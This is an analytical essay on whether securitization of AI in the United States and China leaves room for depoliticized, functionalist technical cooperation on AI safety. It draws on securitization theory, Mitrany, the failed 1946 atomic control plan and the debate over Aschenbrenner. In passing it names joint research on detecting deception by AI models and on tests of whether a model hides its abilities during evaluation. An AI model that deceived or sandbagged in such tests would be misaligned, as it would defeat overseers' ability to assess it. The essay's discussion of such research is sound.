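# Securitization of AI and the prospects for depoliticized technical cooperation on AI safety

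## What securitization means and what functionalism assumes

In international relations, securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or bans on contact. Scholars in Copenhagen developed the idea as the Cold War ended, and researchers have since used it to study migration, disease, energy and the environment. Functionalism is an older theory, associated with the Romanian-born political theorist David Mitrany (1888–1975). Functionalists hold that states can cooperate on shared technical tasks, such as running a postal service or controlling an epidemic, even while they disagree about almost everything else.

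Functionalist cooperation works only if specialists can do the joint work on technical grounds while their governments keep it separate from high politics, meaning matters of state survival and power as opposed to welfare and administration. Securitization can end that separation. Once a government and its public accept that a technology bears on national survival, an engineer's comparison of test results with a colleague in a rival state becomes a security matter as well as a technical one, and officials will want to know what she shared.

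AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing, verification and alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend). Much of this looks like a shared technical task in the functionalist sense, since a serious failure in either the United States or China could hurt the other. But officials in both countries also regard AI as a source of military and economic power. How far specialists could keep safety work out of the rivalry between the two countries depends partly on the technology, partly on how securitization happens, and partly on whether functionalists were right about what "technical" means.

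### Security as an act of speech

Debates about security in the 1980s were mostly about which threats should count as security problems. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected to two premises that both sides shared: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He borrowed his alternative from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had noticed that some sentences, such as "I do" at a wedding, perform an action instead of describing one. Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is also an action. A state's representative who describes a development this way moves it into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

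Threats such as missiles exist whether or not a minister mentions them, but the size of a danger does not determine how a society handles it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorist attacks each year. People accept road deaths as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of rights and wars.

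Wæver distinguishes security talk by its focus on survival. If a state loses its sovereignty, every other question it faces becomes irrelevant. This is the basis for claiming that a threat to sovereignty must come first and that it justifies breaking rules.

Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built these ideas into a full model in *Security* (1998), the founding text of what people now call the Copenhagen School. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter, lay out the sequence. The American case for war against Iraq in 2003 makes a convenient illustration:

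1. A securitizing actor speaks. This is usually someone with authority, here President George W. Bush, though lobbyists and pressure groups can try too.
2. The actor names a threat: Saddam Hussein's supposed stock of weapons of mass destruction.
3. The actor names a referent object, the thing said to be threatened and in need of protection. Here it was the United States. In other cases it has been an economy, a national identity or a species, and where it is something above the state, such as humanity, scholars speak of macrosecuritization.
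4. An audience, meaning those whose acceptance the actor needs, agrees or refuses. A majority of Americans agreed.
5. Exceptional measures follow, in this case an invasion.

Steps 1 to 3 make up a securitizing move, an attempt to present the issue as an existential threat. The move becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it. Many moves fail, and success depends on circumstances such as the speaker's standing and the setting.

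Wæver's preferred example of failed securitization is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, the communist regimes there had been able to suppress challenges from below by labelling them security matters. Then the elites themselves lost confidence, and when the crisis came nobody wanted to issue the call to order. He also points out that securitization has a downside even when it works, because a leader who declares a question existential stakes their general authority on winning it.

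The model is weakest in its account of the audience. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) find the 1998 criterion vague because it requires an argument to resonate enough to make emergency measures legitimate but does not indicate how to measure resonance. In the case of Iraq, Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won his vote in Parliament, so it is unclear whether the threat had been securitized in Britain. Roe, whose study of the case the review discusses, separates moral support from formal support, and Blair had only the formal kind. Salter divides the audience further into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations.

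The review's most useful idea in practice is probably the "enabling audience", the audience whose consent empowers someone to act. A new AI statute needs a legislature's consent, but refusing a visa to a foreign researcher may need only a few officials to agree, and the public's view of AI hardly matters to that decision.

### The scale from non-politicized to securitized

The Copenhagen scholars place every issue on a three-point scale. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and the public does not argue about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments have to make decisions about it and spend money on it, and opponents can object in the usual ways. A securitized issue is no longer handled under the normal rules of politics. Buzan and his co-authors describe securitization as framing an issue "either as a special kind of politics or as above politics"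 (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking).

Desecuritization moves an issue out of the security domain and back into ordinary politics, or "normal bargaining processes" in the words of the 1998 book that Baele and Thomson cite. The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization to securitization, because treating an issue as an emergency leaves less room for anyone to contest decisions.

The Copenhagen scale measures how people handle a problem, not how serious the problem is. A government can treat a chemical hazard as grave, fund research on it and regulate it strictly without invoking an enemy or an emergency. That is a risk-based framing, and it counts as politicized on the scale.

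Wæver used the environment to explain why this difference matters. The security tradition developed around contests in which one state tries to impose its will on another, but pollution mostly has no hostile will behind it. Calling pollution a security problem therefore brings in ill-suited habits, such as relying on centralized state responses, looking for culprits abroad and paying less attention to one's own contribution. He sided with analysts, including Buzan, who would rather have producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs as part of the economic agenda. Some AI hazards resemble pollution more than invasion, because a system that fails in a way its developers never intended has no enemy behind it. The comparison is weaker when somebody could use the same system as a weapon.

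There is also a decent argument for securitization. Buzan recognized that the security label mobilizes people like little else, and some critics of the Copenhagen School think the climate crisis is bad enough that governments ought to securitize it. That argument will appeal to anyone who wants money and urgent attention for AI safety. Wæver would reply that the label also determines who takes charge and what tools they use.

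### Security through routine

In the model described so far, securitization depends on someone saying something. The main amendment drops that requirement. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, contrasts the "philosophical" version, built on speech acts, with a "sociological" one built on practices, and claims that many security problems develop "with little if any discursive design".

Balzacq disagrees with the Copenhagen School partly about how speech works. In the speech-act version, security is like a wedding, which takes effect when the right person says the right words under the right conditions. Balzacq sees something closer to persuasion, in which speakers use metaphors, emotion, silence and sometimes lies, and the result depends on the context and on how much power each side has. He also thinks speaker and audience shape each other, and that a researcher has to find out in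 each case who the audience was.

The bigger departure comes from researchers often called the Paris School, who study officials at work. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher Michel Foucault. From Bourdieu they take the idea of a field, a social space whose members share interests, ways of knowing and ingrained habits. Didier Bigo applied it to police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whom he calls insecurity professionals. As Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recount, he found that these professionals had grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, so that security methods crowded out other ways of seeing all four. Asylum can therefore become a security issue without anyone arguing in public that asylum seekers endanger the state's survival, because the same kinds of officers handle it with the same kinds of tools they use for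 terrorism and drug trafficking.

The review collects several such cases. Basaran studied waiting zones inside airports, which look like exceptional measures, and found that governments had often set them up through ordinary laws. Balzacq studied the European Union's systems for exchanging information on internal and external security, where linking databases extended the reach of the security field and turned some officials into security professionals. Huysmans adds that technical tools such as computer networks often precede and shape the political framing. The review concludes that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitization has happened.

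That conclusion risks making the concept too broad. If a routine form can securitize an issue, nearly any regulation that controls access might qualify, and the concept would no longer distinguish security measures from ordinary rules. Wæver had warned of a similar problem when other scholars wanted to extend "security" to every human need. One workable test is to ask whether officials would apply the same rule if the foreign party were an ally. A laboratory that checks every visitor's biosafety training is regulating a hazard, whereas one that screens visitors by nationality, on instructions from a counter-intelligence office, is handling a threat, even if nobody there has ever used the word. On this reading, practices still fit the definition of securitization because the people who run and obey the routine have accepted the threat in what they do, so researchers can look for acceptance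 in conduct as well as in votes and polls.

### What each version counts as evidence

An analyst who works with the speech-act version starts from texts such as speeches, strategy documents and legislative hearings. The texts must present a particular referent object as facing a threat to its survival. The analyst then looks for some sign that the enabling audience accepted the claim, and for a measure that breaks with the earlier rules. In a study of trafficking in Central Asia, Jackson proposed policy change as the indicator of successful securitization. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note that this is difficult to apply because policies change by degrees. A budget increase of a tenth after an alarming speech, for example, is weak evidence that securitization succeeded.

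An analyst who works with the practice version instead examines who attends the meeting, which office has to sign, which questions appear on the application form, and when they were added. The telling evidence is often a transfer of authority, where a security official now makes a decision that a department head or a research funder used to make.

Suppose a university wants to host a researcher from a rival state for joint work on detecting deception by AI models. If nobody has described this kind of research as a threat in speeches or laws, the topic seems politicized at most. But inside the university, the visa might take nine months, there might be a new form about foreign affiliations, and a professor might end the collaboration because the invitation isn't worth the trouble. Judged by those practices, the topic is securitized.

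In judging whether cooperation will happen, routines deserve at least as much weight as rhetoric. But routines can also mislead, since a nine-month delay may come from an understaffed consulate. Speeches still matter for large commitments, because a formal agreement between governments needs political leaders who can defend it in public. Balzacq treats the two versions as ideal types and expects most real studies to combine them. Researchers have mostly studied securitizing moves that succeeded, which probably makes securitization look easier than it is.

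### Mitrany's argument

Mitrany published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, while others were drafting constitutions for a postwar federation or a stronger League of Nations. He thought they were wrong to ask states to settle the question of sovereignty before they had any habit of working together. Five years later, in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) said that he represented no theory, only an anxiety, and still complained that reformers seemed "more ready to fight over a theory than to pull together on a problem".

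He proposed starting with needs that cross borders and creating an agency for each, with a structure suited to its task. Railways would be organized by continent, shipping between continents, and aviation and broadcasting on a close to worldwide scale. Membership could differ between agencies, since a state with no coast has little reason to join a shipping authority. His model was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency that could work across several American states without a change to the US Constitution. It covered those states because the river system it managed ran through all of them.

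Choosing tasks by function appealed to him for three reasons. States could agree that they needed safe air routes without agreeing about capitalism. Each agency would receive only the powers its job required, so governments would give up too little sovereignty at a time to provoke a fight. And as people came to rely on more of these services, a war that cut them off would do more harm. Ernst Haas and other neofunctionalists later added that cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on related tasks, an effect they called spillover.

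Mitrany wanted specialists to run the agencies, reasoning that people who know a job can work out what it requires, while diplomats will turn it into a contest over prestige. This idea came partly from Arthur Salter, a British official who had helped to manage Allied shipping in the First World War. *Experiments in international administration* (2015) traces how Salter's vision of a "depoliticised transnational expertocracy" inspired Mitrany among others. Salter's experts sat on international advisory bodies that stayed connected to national ministries. Mitrany went further and hoped that functional agencies might eventually replace the system of states. Rival governments today would find Salter's arrangement much easier to accept, though it also makes it easy for ministers to influence the experts.

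Functionalism depends on a distinction between the technical and the political. Mitrany believed in what he called technical self-determination, the idea that the nature of a function would show what powers and organization it needed. *International functionalism and democracy* reports that he made no provision for democracy inside the agencies because he assumed nobody would contest the technocrats' decisions, and that several critics have called this antidemocratic and naive. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* contains a similar criticism, that he put too much faith in common needs and ended up suggesting that experts could resolve political conflicts by debating them.

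The critics have a point. A hydrologist can work out where a dam would generate the most power, but not whether the power is worth the farms that the reservoir will flood, because that depends on whose interests count for more. The same technical function can also serve different purposes. While Mitrany was praising the Tennessee Valley Authority, it was supplying electricity to Oak Ridge, where the US Army's wartime programme enriched uranium for an atomic bomb.

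How serious this problem is depends on how much of Mitrany's theory one needs. *International functionalism and democracy* offers a partial defence, arguing that technical self-determination, as a rule for how agencies make decisions, was added to the functionalist logic and can be separated from it. That seems right. One can give up the belief that the nature of a task settles every question about it and still hold that states do better to cooperate task by task. Cooperation on AI safety requires only the more modest claim that, for some tasks, the parties already agree on the aim and specialists can settle most of the remaining disagreements with evidence. But it also requires governments to leave those tasks alone, and Mitrany had little to offer on how to stop a government from later deciding that a task concerns its survival.

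### From security to politics, and from politics to administration

When a government takes an issue out of the security domain, the issue moves into politics on the Copenhagen scale, which is where the scale's proponents want it. Wæver sums up his programme as "less security, more politics!" and his main historical case is détente. Through the 1970s and 1980s, Western governments tried to persuade the Eastern regimes to stop treating ordinary contact across the Iron Curtain as a danger to the state. Wæver calls the result negotiated desecuritization and thinks it softened the Eastern systems, although he doubts that it directly brought about the change of 1989. Day to day, détente produced intensely political arguments over human rights and over what counted as interference in another state's affairs, and nobody handed these arguments over to technicians.

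For a functionalist, returning an issue to ordinary politics is not enough, because governments link issues there. One may hold up an agreement on AI testing to gain something on tariffs, and a legislature may cut the budget for joint research because it is angry about a detained journalist. Neither case involves an emergency, but either would stop the kind of cooperation that Mitrany had in mind. Depoliticized technical cooperation is joint work that specialists run on technical grounds and that states keep separate from their political disputes. It therefore also requires the parties to agree, after the issue has returned to politics, to leave it with specialists and not use it to bargain over other issues.

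The Copenhagen scale has no clear place for a functional agency. Such an agency does not count as non-politicized, because governments created it and pay for it, but it is public policy that people have stopped arguing about. Presenting an issue as one that only experts can judge, which scholars call technification, does not make it non-politicized either, because this can hide a political choice without removing it.

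Wæver and Mitrany also want different outcomes. Desecuritization appeals to Wæver because it reopens an issue to dispute, while Mitrany hoped that dispute would fall away. Anyone who wants both has to explain why the dispute should resume and then stop. The most plausible answer is that elected leaders and legislatures first debate openly what specialists may share and with whom, and the specialists then work within those limits. This arrangement would at least have the consent that Mitrany's critics found missing, but it would also be revocable, so the specialists' work would be only partly insulated from politics.

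The two steps can fail separately. If an issue never leaves the security domain, security officials still decide who may talk to whom. Under the practice version, this can continue long after a president has announced a thaw, because the forms and clearance rules are still in force. If the issue has returned to politics but gone no further, researchers can get their visas, but the talks can still stall over an unrelated grievance or over whose standards to use. Repealing a security rule would not settle a dispute over standards, but someone looking at a stalled dialogue on AI safety from outside could easily mistake one failure for the other.

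Securitization scholars usually study whole issues, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to stop treating AI as a whole as a security matter. Mitrany started instead with individual tasks. A shared method for checking whether a model hides its abilities during a test is one such task, and it might conceivably go through both steps even if the rest of AI goes through neither. Bigo's work gives a reason to doubt this, because the security professionals he studied kept extending their methods to related matters, and a test for a dangerous capability is very closely related to the capability itself.

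## AI presented as a threat to the nation and as a threat to humanity

What officials believe AI endangers partly determines whether specialists can keep a safety task separate from their governments' disputes. An official who sees AI mainly as something a rival could use against the nation will want to keep a test for dangerous capabilities secret, while one who thinks AI systems could harm everyone has a reason to share the test, even with the rival. American and Chinese officials have described AI both as a threat to the nation and as a threat to humanity, and scholars disagree about whether the first description tends to prevail over the second.

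### What American texts present as the danger

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on American language about AI. It covers 25 speech acts, meaning texts and public statements from people or bodies with enough authority to affect public debate. The sources are government institutions such as the White House and the State Department, American scientific organizations and individual experts, and the press, chiefly CNN and *The New York Times*.

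The two researchers labeled passages in these texts with 30 codes, among them "adversary", "regulation", "militarization" and "catastrophic". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after a round of reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and reread the passages where the most important codes overlapped.

To interpret the counts they adapted a scheme that Rhinard and colleagues had developed for climate policy. It has three categories:

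| | Threat-based language | Risk-based language | Ordinary political language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the problem | Direct, existential harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that governments can measure and adjust |
| Proposed response | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | Trade-offs with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

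Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle category risk-based securitization because people who frame AI this way still treat it as a security problem. That name is too strong on the Copenhagen scale, where a risk-based framing counts as politicized rather than securitized.

The vocabulary varied with the topic. Passages about regulation overlapped with the code "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once, while passages about militarization overlapped with "adversary" 18 times.

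The sharpest contrast is between the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress, and President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which among other things required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%. Biden mentioned dangers to national security, including some from biotechnology and cyberattacks, but presented them as problems to address through standards and reporting rules. The commission wrote about China as a competitor, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 references to the country in its report.

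They think the difference comes largely from each institution's job, since a national security commission tends to look for threats and a civilian department for something to regulate. The president in office may also matter, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. But they consider this inconclusive, because Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI reads much more like risk management than his 2019 order on American leadership in AI. Two of the 25 texts fit neither pattern. They found no enemy, no future danger and nothing in need of protection in one of these, a 2024 State Department statement.

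I would not lean hard on the percentages is what a cautious reader might conclude, for several reasons.

The researchers examined only 25 texts and chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their results cannot show how common security language is in American AI policy as a whole. The figures also partly reflect subject matter. In a report on AI and national security from the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan office that briefs legislators, "militarization" reached 43.7% of codings, four times the commission's figure. Explaining military programmes to Congress requires military vocabulary, but it does not involve asking for emergency powers. The study cites the commission's 2019 interim report, but 696 references to China seems a lot for that document, and the count may come from the much longer final report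 of 2021.

A larger limit is that counting words can identify securitizing moves but cannot show whether an audience accepted them.

The texts also predate Trump's second term. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the study's main example of risk-based language no longer describes American policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects some of the language that replaced it. Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Companies used similar arguments. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

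Biden had treated security risks as a reason to regulate AI. In 2025, regulation itself was presented as a security risk because it might slow the country down. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". It led to an unusual kind of exceptional measure, the removal of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, whose supporters said that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban a few weeks later. In Copenhagen terms, the two chambers were separate audiences for the same securitizing move, and only the House accepted it.

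The administration still addressed some safety concerns. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but it also includes measures on biosecurity and on testing advanced models for national security risks.

### Security talk inside China

The Copenhagen model assumes a leader who must persuade an audience. The Chinese central government can usually act without a contested vote, but it still needs others to carry out its plans. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examines official discourse and argues that the central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. These audiences show their acceptance by helping to carry out the plans. For example, a provincial government might build a research park, or a company might invest in chips it could have bought more cheaply abroad.

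In Zeng's account, the message is persuasive because of China's historical anxieties about its technology and the regime's need for security, and competition with the United States reinforces it. The referent object therefore includes both the nation's position, which American leaders also want to protect, and the rule of the Communist Party. Zeng thinks the strategy could backfire because security language, though it helps to convince people at home, may also push policy in an inward-looking, techno-nationalist direction that harms the AI industry it was supposed to help.

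In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) writes that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind and about a system that might spread ideas the Party could not control. They regulated generative AI to preserve domestic stability while trying to speed up China's own AI development. When the Chinese company DeepSeek then produced strong models, the Americans became anxious. Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer makes the other feel less safe.

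It is easy to overstate how much of Chinese AI policy follows from security concerns. A year before his securitization article, Zeng argued in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020) that foreign observers were wrong to see a coherent, geopolitical master plan. He traced the country's AI plans mainly to domestic groups that compete for resources and have economic motives. This is compatible with his securitization argument. If leaders in Beijing call AI vital to the nation, a mayor who wants a subsidy has a reason to repeat the phrase, and a researcher who counts such phrases will overestimate how much geopolitics motivates the mayor.

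Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as competing aims whose balance has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how leaders judge China's technology and economy. Bartley puts more weight on central control, arguing that the Party's securitization of strategic technologies increasingly challenges the older view that authority is fragmented, and that local governments and private firms now face pressure to align with national security goals. Day to day, firms and local officials probably respond more to economic motives than to security concerns, which matter more in determining what they are not allowed to do. These limits matter most for joint safety work, because a Chinese laboratory might want a foreign partner for good commercial reasons and still need permission from someone more concerned with security.

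Chinese officials also speak on behalf of humanity. The State Council's 2017 AI plan described the technology as a new focus of international competition, while the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called AI governance a common task for all countries that bears on humanity's future. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which complicates translation. An official who uses it might be referring to an engineering fault, a foreign attack or a danger to Party rule.

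### Claims made for humanity

The Copenhagen School long paid little attention to security claims above the level of the state. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain that this was because states and similar groups can easily present each other as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. They had come to think that more was happening at the higher level than they had allowed for, and they introduced the term macrosecuritization to study it.

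A macrosecuritization organizes smaller conflicts around one central danger. The Cold War did this for regional disputes on several continents, but it did not unite the two sides, since each claimed to be defending universal values against the other. Claims about AI can also take this form, such as the claim that the "free world" has to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

Other claims take humanity as a whole as their referent object. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that humanity is the usual referent object in American technical and scientific texts. They classify the extinction statement as threat-based but place the statements from the scientists' dialogues on AI safety closer to risk management, because those signatories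 wanted research and international governance more than emergency powers.

The political scientist Nathan Sears examined in his dissertation whether such claims can succeed, and asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to human survival. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* summarizes his work. He argued that because no world authority can act for humanity, the great powers are the audience that decides whether a macrosecuritization succeeds. They hear competing claims that a technology or hazard endangers everyone and that it endangers the nation, because a rival may gain from it. In his view, if the claim about the nation prevails, rivalry leads each power to put its own strength ahead of common survival, and the macrosecuritization fails.

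Sears names three conditions that influence which story wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- which domestic groups have the power and the interest to persuade the government;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

He studied attempts to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. In his summary, failure comes when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

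### The failure to control atomic energy in 1946

The atomic case is directly connected to functionalism. In early 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department worked out a plan for an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, also ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Mitrany had taken as his model. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking.

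The advisers divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. The new authority would own or run everything dangerous, including uranium mines and plants that could make bomb material, while states could carry on with safe activities such as medical research under licence. The advisers doubted that inspectors could keep up with many national programmes. But if only the authority could lawfully do the dangerous work, any national plant of that kind would itself be a warning. The plan was strongly functionalist because it created a technical agency whose powers followed from its task.

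President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He had altered the plan so that states would lose their veto over punishments for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange controls afterwards. He refused to give up the veto. On 1 July, with the talks under way, the US military tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own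 bomb in 1949.

Sears's three conditions fit these events fairly well. The distribution of power was uneven and about to change, since the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working on it. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control, but they lost influence over policy after the war. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) describes Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb required such drastic measures, while Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

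But the talks could also have failed because each government feared that the other might cheat. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Two governments that sincerely feared for humanity could have broken off talks over these terms, even if neither believed that the nation mattered more than the species.

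*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers a different explanation of the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. Proposals to protect all of humanity tend to challenge the system of sovereign states, and policymakers who work within that system are inclined to "eternalize" the danger, that is, to come to see it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. On this account, a better relationship between Truman and Stalin would have helped less than Sears's thesis suggests.

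Timing may also have mattered. The lock-in article argues that when a dangerous technology is new, people disagree about how bad it is, and by the time they agree, armies and alliances depend on it. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars less frequent but the worst war far more destructive, so each generation has some reason to accept that trade-off and pass the remaining risk to the next. Advanced AI could follow the same pattern if each new system brought large benefits and only a small immediate danger. The article presents this only as a possibility, and makes the case more confidently for climate engineering.

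### The dispute over Aschenbrenner's essay

Sears's thesis became part of a current debate in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and then founded an AI investment firm. He expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within years and thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that the United States therefore had to build it before China, and he expected the government to end up running the project. He worried most that China might steal the weights of an advanced model (the numbers that make up a trained system) just as AI began to automate AI research.

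He argued that a lead over China would also give the United States time to work on safety. If the country were one or two years ahead, it could spend an extra six months on alignment at the critical point, but it could not do so with a lead of only a month or two. He was also optimistic that researchers could solve alignment given the longer lead.

Critics who drew on Sears replied that summer that an essay like this helps create the race it describes. If officials in both capitals believe that survival depends on getting superintelligence first, they will race whether or not the other side is close. The critics also doubted that anyone would use the lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after it was clear that Germany would not have one, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. A government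 would have to securitize AI to build the lead and then desecuritize it to use the lead for safety, and by then the people in charge would be those least inclined to slow down.

The critics also objected that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development, the main alternative to his plan, almost without argument. They argued that if superintelligence really could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival who saw it coming would have a reason to attack first. They drew some hope from this, because neither side would want to provoke such an attack. They also pointed out that neither side yet had superintelligence to give up, whereas in 1946 one side already had the bomb.

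Some readers of the exchange thought that the critics had relied too heavily on Sears's work. In Sears's terms, a macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak presents something as a threat to humanity and states do not do enough to reduce it. One problem is that this definition makes inadequate protection part of failure, so it cannot prove that national security claims are dangerous. Critics would have to show that the claims caused the states' inaction. One critic who had argued from the definition conceded that he had worded the argument badly, and added that states might sometimes act effectively even after a macrosecuritization had failed.

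Another problem is the small number of cases. Two of Sears's three main cases took place during the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the third, AI, is unfinished. Rivalry could explain both the national security talk and the lack of cooperation, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Sears's first condition, the distribution of power, fits this explanation. A better test of whether the language has its own effect would compare two periods with similar levels of rivalry but different kinds of security talk.

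Claims made on behalf of humanity have had some success, as in the campaigns over the ozone layer and over nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the earth. Scientists were prominent in both campaigns. But the ozone agreement was also easier to reach because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and no government thought that giving up aerosol propellants would weaken it militarily.

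Some people who accepted much of the criticism of Aschenbrenner still raised a practical objection. If neither a pause nor a common effort for humanity is likely, they argued, the national security establishment may be the only part of government with the money and authority to do anything about dangerous AI. The critics replied that ordinary regulation could cover much of what safety requires, including better protection of model weights.

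Both sides probably claim too much. Aschenbrenner presented a choice as inevitable, and Sears's cases show that governments have sometimes seriously considered the alternative. But three cases cannot show that national security claims always ruin common protection. They are better evidence of a tendency, which should be strongest where a technology could give a large military advantage to whoever has it first. AI as a whole meets that condition, but it is less obvious that every safety problem within AI does.

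### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether a claim made for humanity is the cooperative option, as the argument so far has treated it. They discuss an earlier article in which Sears proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object. They find the proposal useful but point out that it is also a securitizing move. Somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's interest and what may be done in its name. They fear that a global security elite will make these decisions, acting within the existing hierarchy of states and extending it.

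Their reasons are partly historical. Powerful states have often justified violence in the name of civilization, and people who spoke for humanity have at times excluded some humans from it. Talk of a single threatened species also hides large differences in how much people contribute to the danger and how exposed they are to it. Hobson and Corry also worry about confusing threats with risks. Endless conditions could lead to harm, so applying emergency logic to risks may have no natural stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that extremely destructive technologies might call for worldwide surveillance.

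Suppose the states with the best AI systems proposed a worldwide limit on more powerful ones and offered to do the inspecting. They might be right about the danger, but the limit would also preserve their lead. Soviet officials had reason to see Baruch's plan this way, since it asked them to stop developing atomic weapons before the Americans had disarmed. Chinese and American officials could each raise the same objection to an AI proposal from the other. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* follows Chinese security language about humanity, civilization and nature through subjects that include the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate, so appeals to common survival are not only Western.

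None of this makes the shared dangers less real, and Hobson and Corry do not claim that it does. But a proposal made in the name of humanity deserves the same questions as one made in the name of a nation. The most important are who would have to stop first and who would control the agency that checks, which the delegates of 1946 never settled.

### When national security serves everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments can sometimes protect everyone while considering only their own interests, which would make Sears's thesis less worrying. They also argue that the referent object matters less than how officials define the threat and which measures they choose.

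Their main example is biological weapons. A government might worry that terrorists could use AI to help make a pathogen. For its own protection, it could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Epidemics cross borders, so other countries would be safer too. Governments also share a motive, because no state wants private groups to acquire the means of mass killing.

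The history of biological weapons gives this some support. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, before the international convention existed. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, it did so to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the world became safer as a result. States acted first on national security grounds and negotiated afterwards, whereas in Sears's thesis claims for humanity have to prevail. But the outcome was mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly violated it by running a huge biological weapons programme.

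Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about AI by accepting the national security argument on its own terms and asking whether giving up safeguards would make a country more secure. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead a country gained by dropping safeguards might disappear within months. The country would also have lost its screening of DNA orders and its risk evaluations of models, leaving both it and its rival more exposed to biological attack. The figure covers only that period, and this part of his argument would be weaker if one country gained a large and lasting lead. The point about biological attack would still hold, because a lead over China would not prevent an attack by terrorists.

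Another example from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells is less promising for cooperation. The American government might force companies to protect their model weights so that China cannot copy them. This would also benefit others by keeping the weights away from criminals and terrorists. But Chinese officials would have every reason to try to get around the measure, because China is its target. Better security might be good for humanity, yet it gives the two governments nothing to work on together. Biological safeguards, by contrast, protect against a third party, and each government gains if the other adopts them too.

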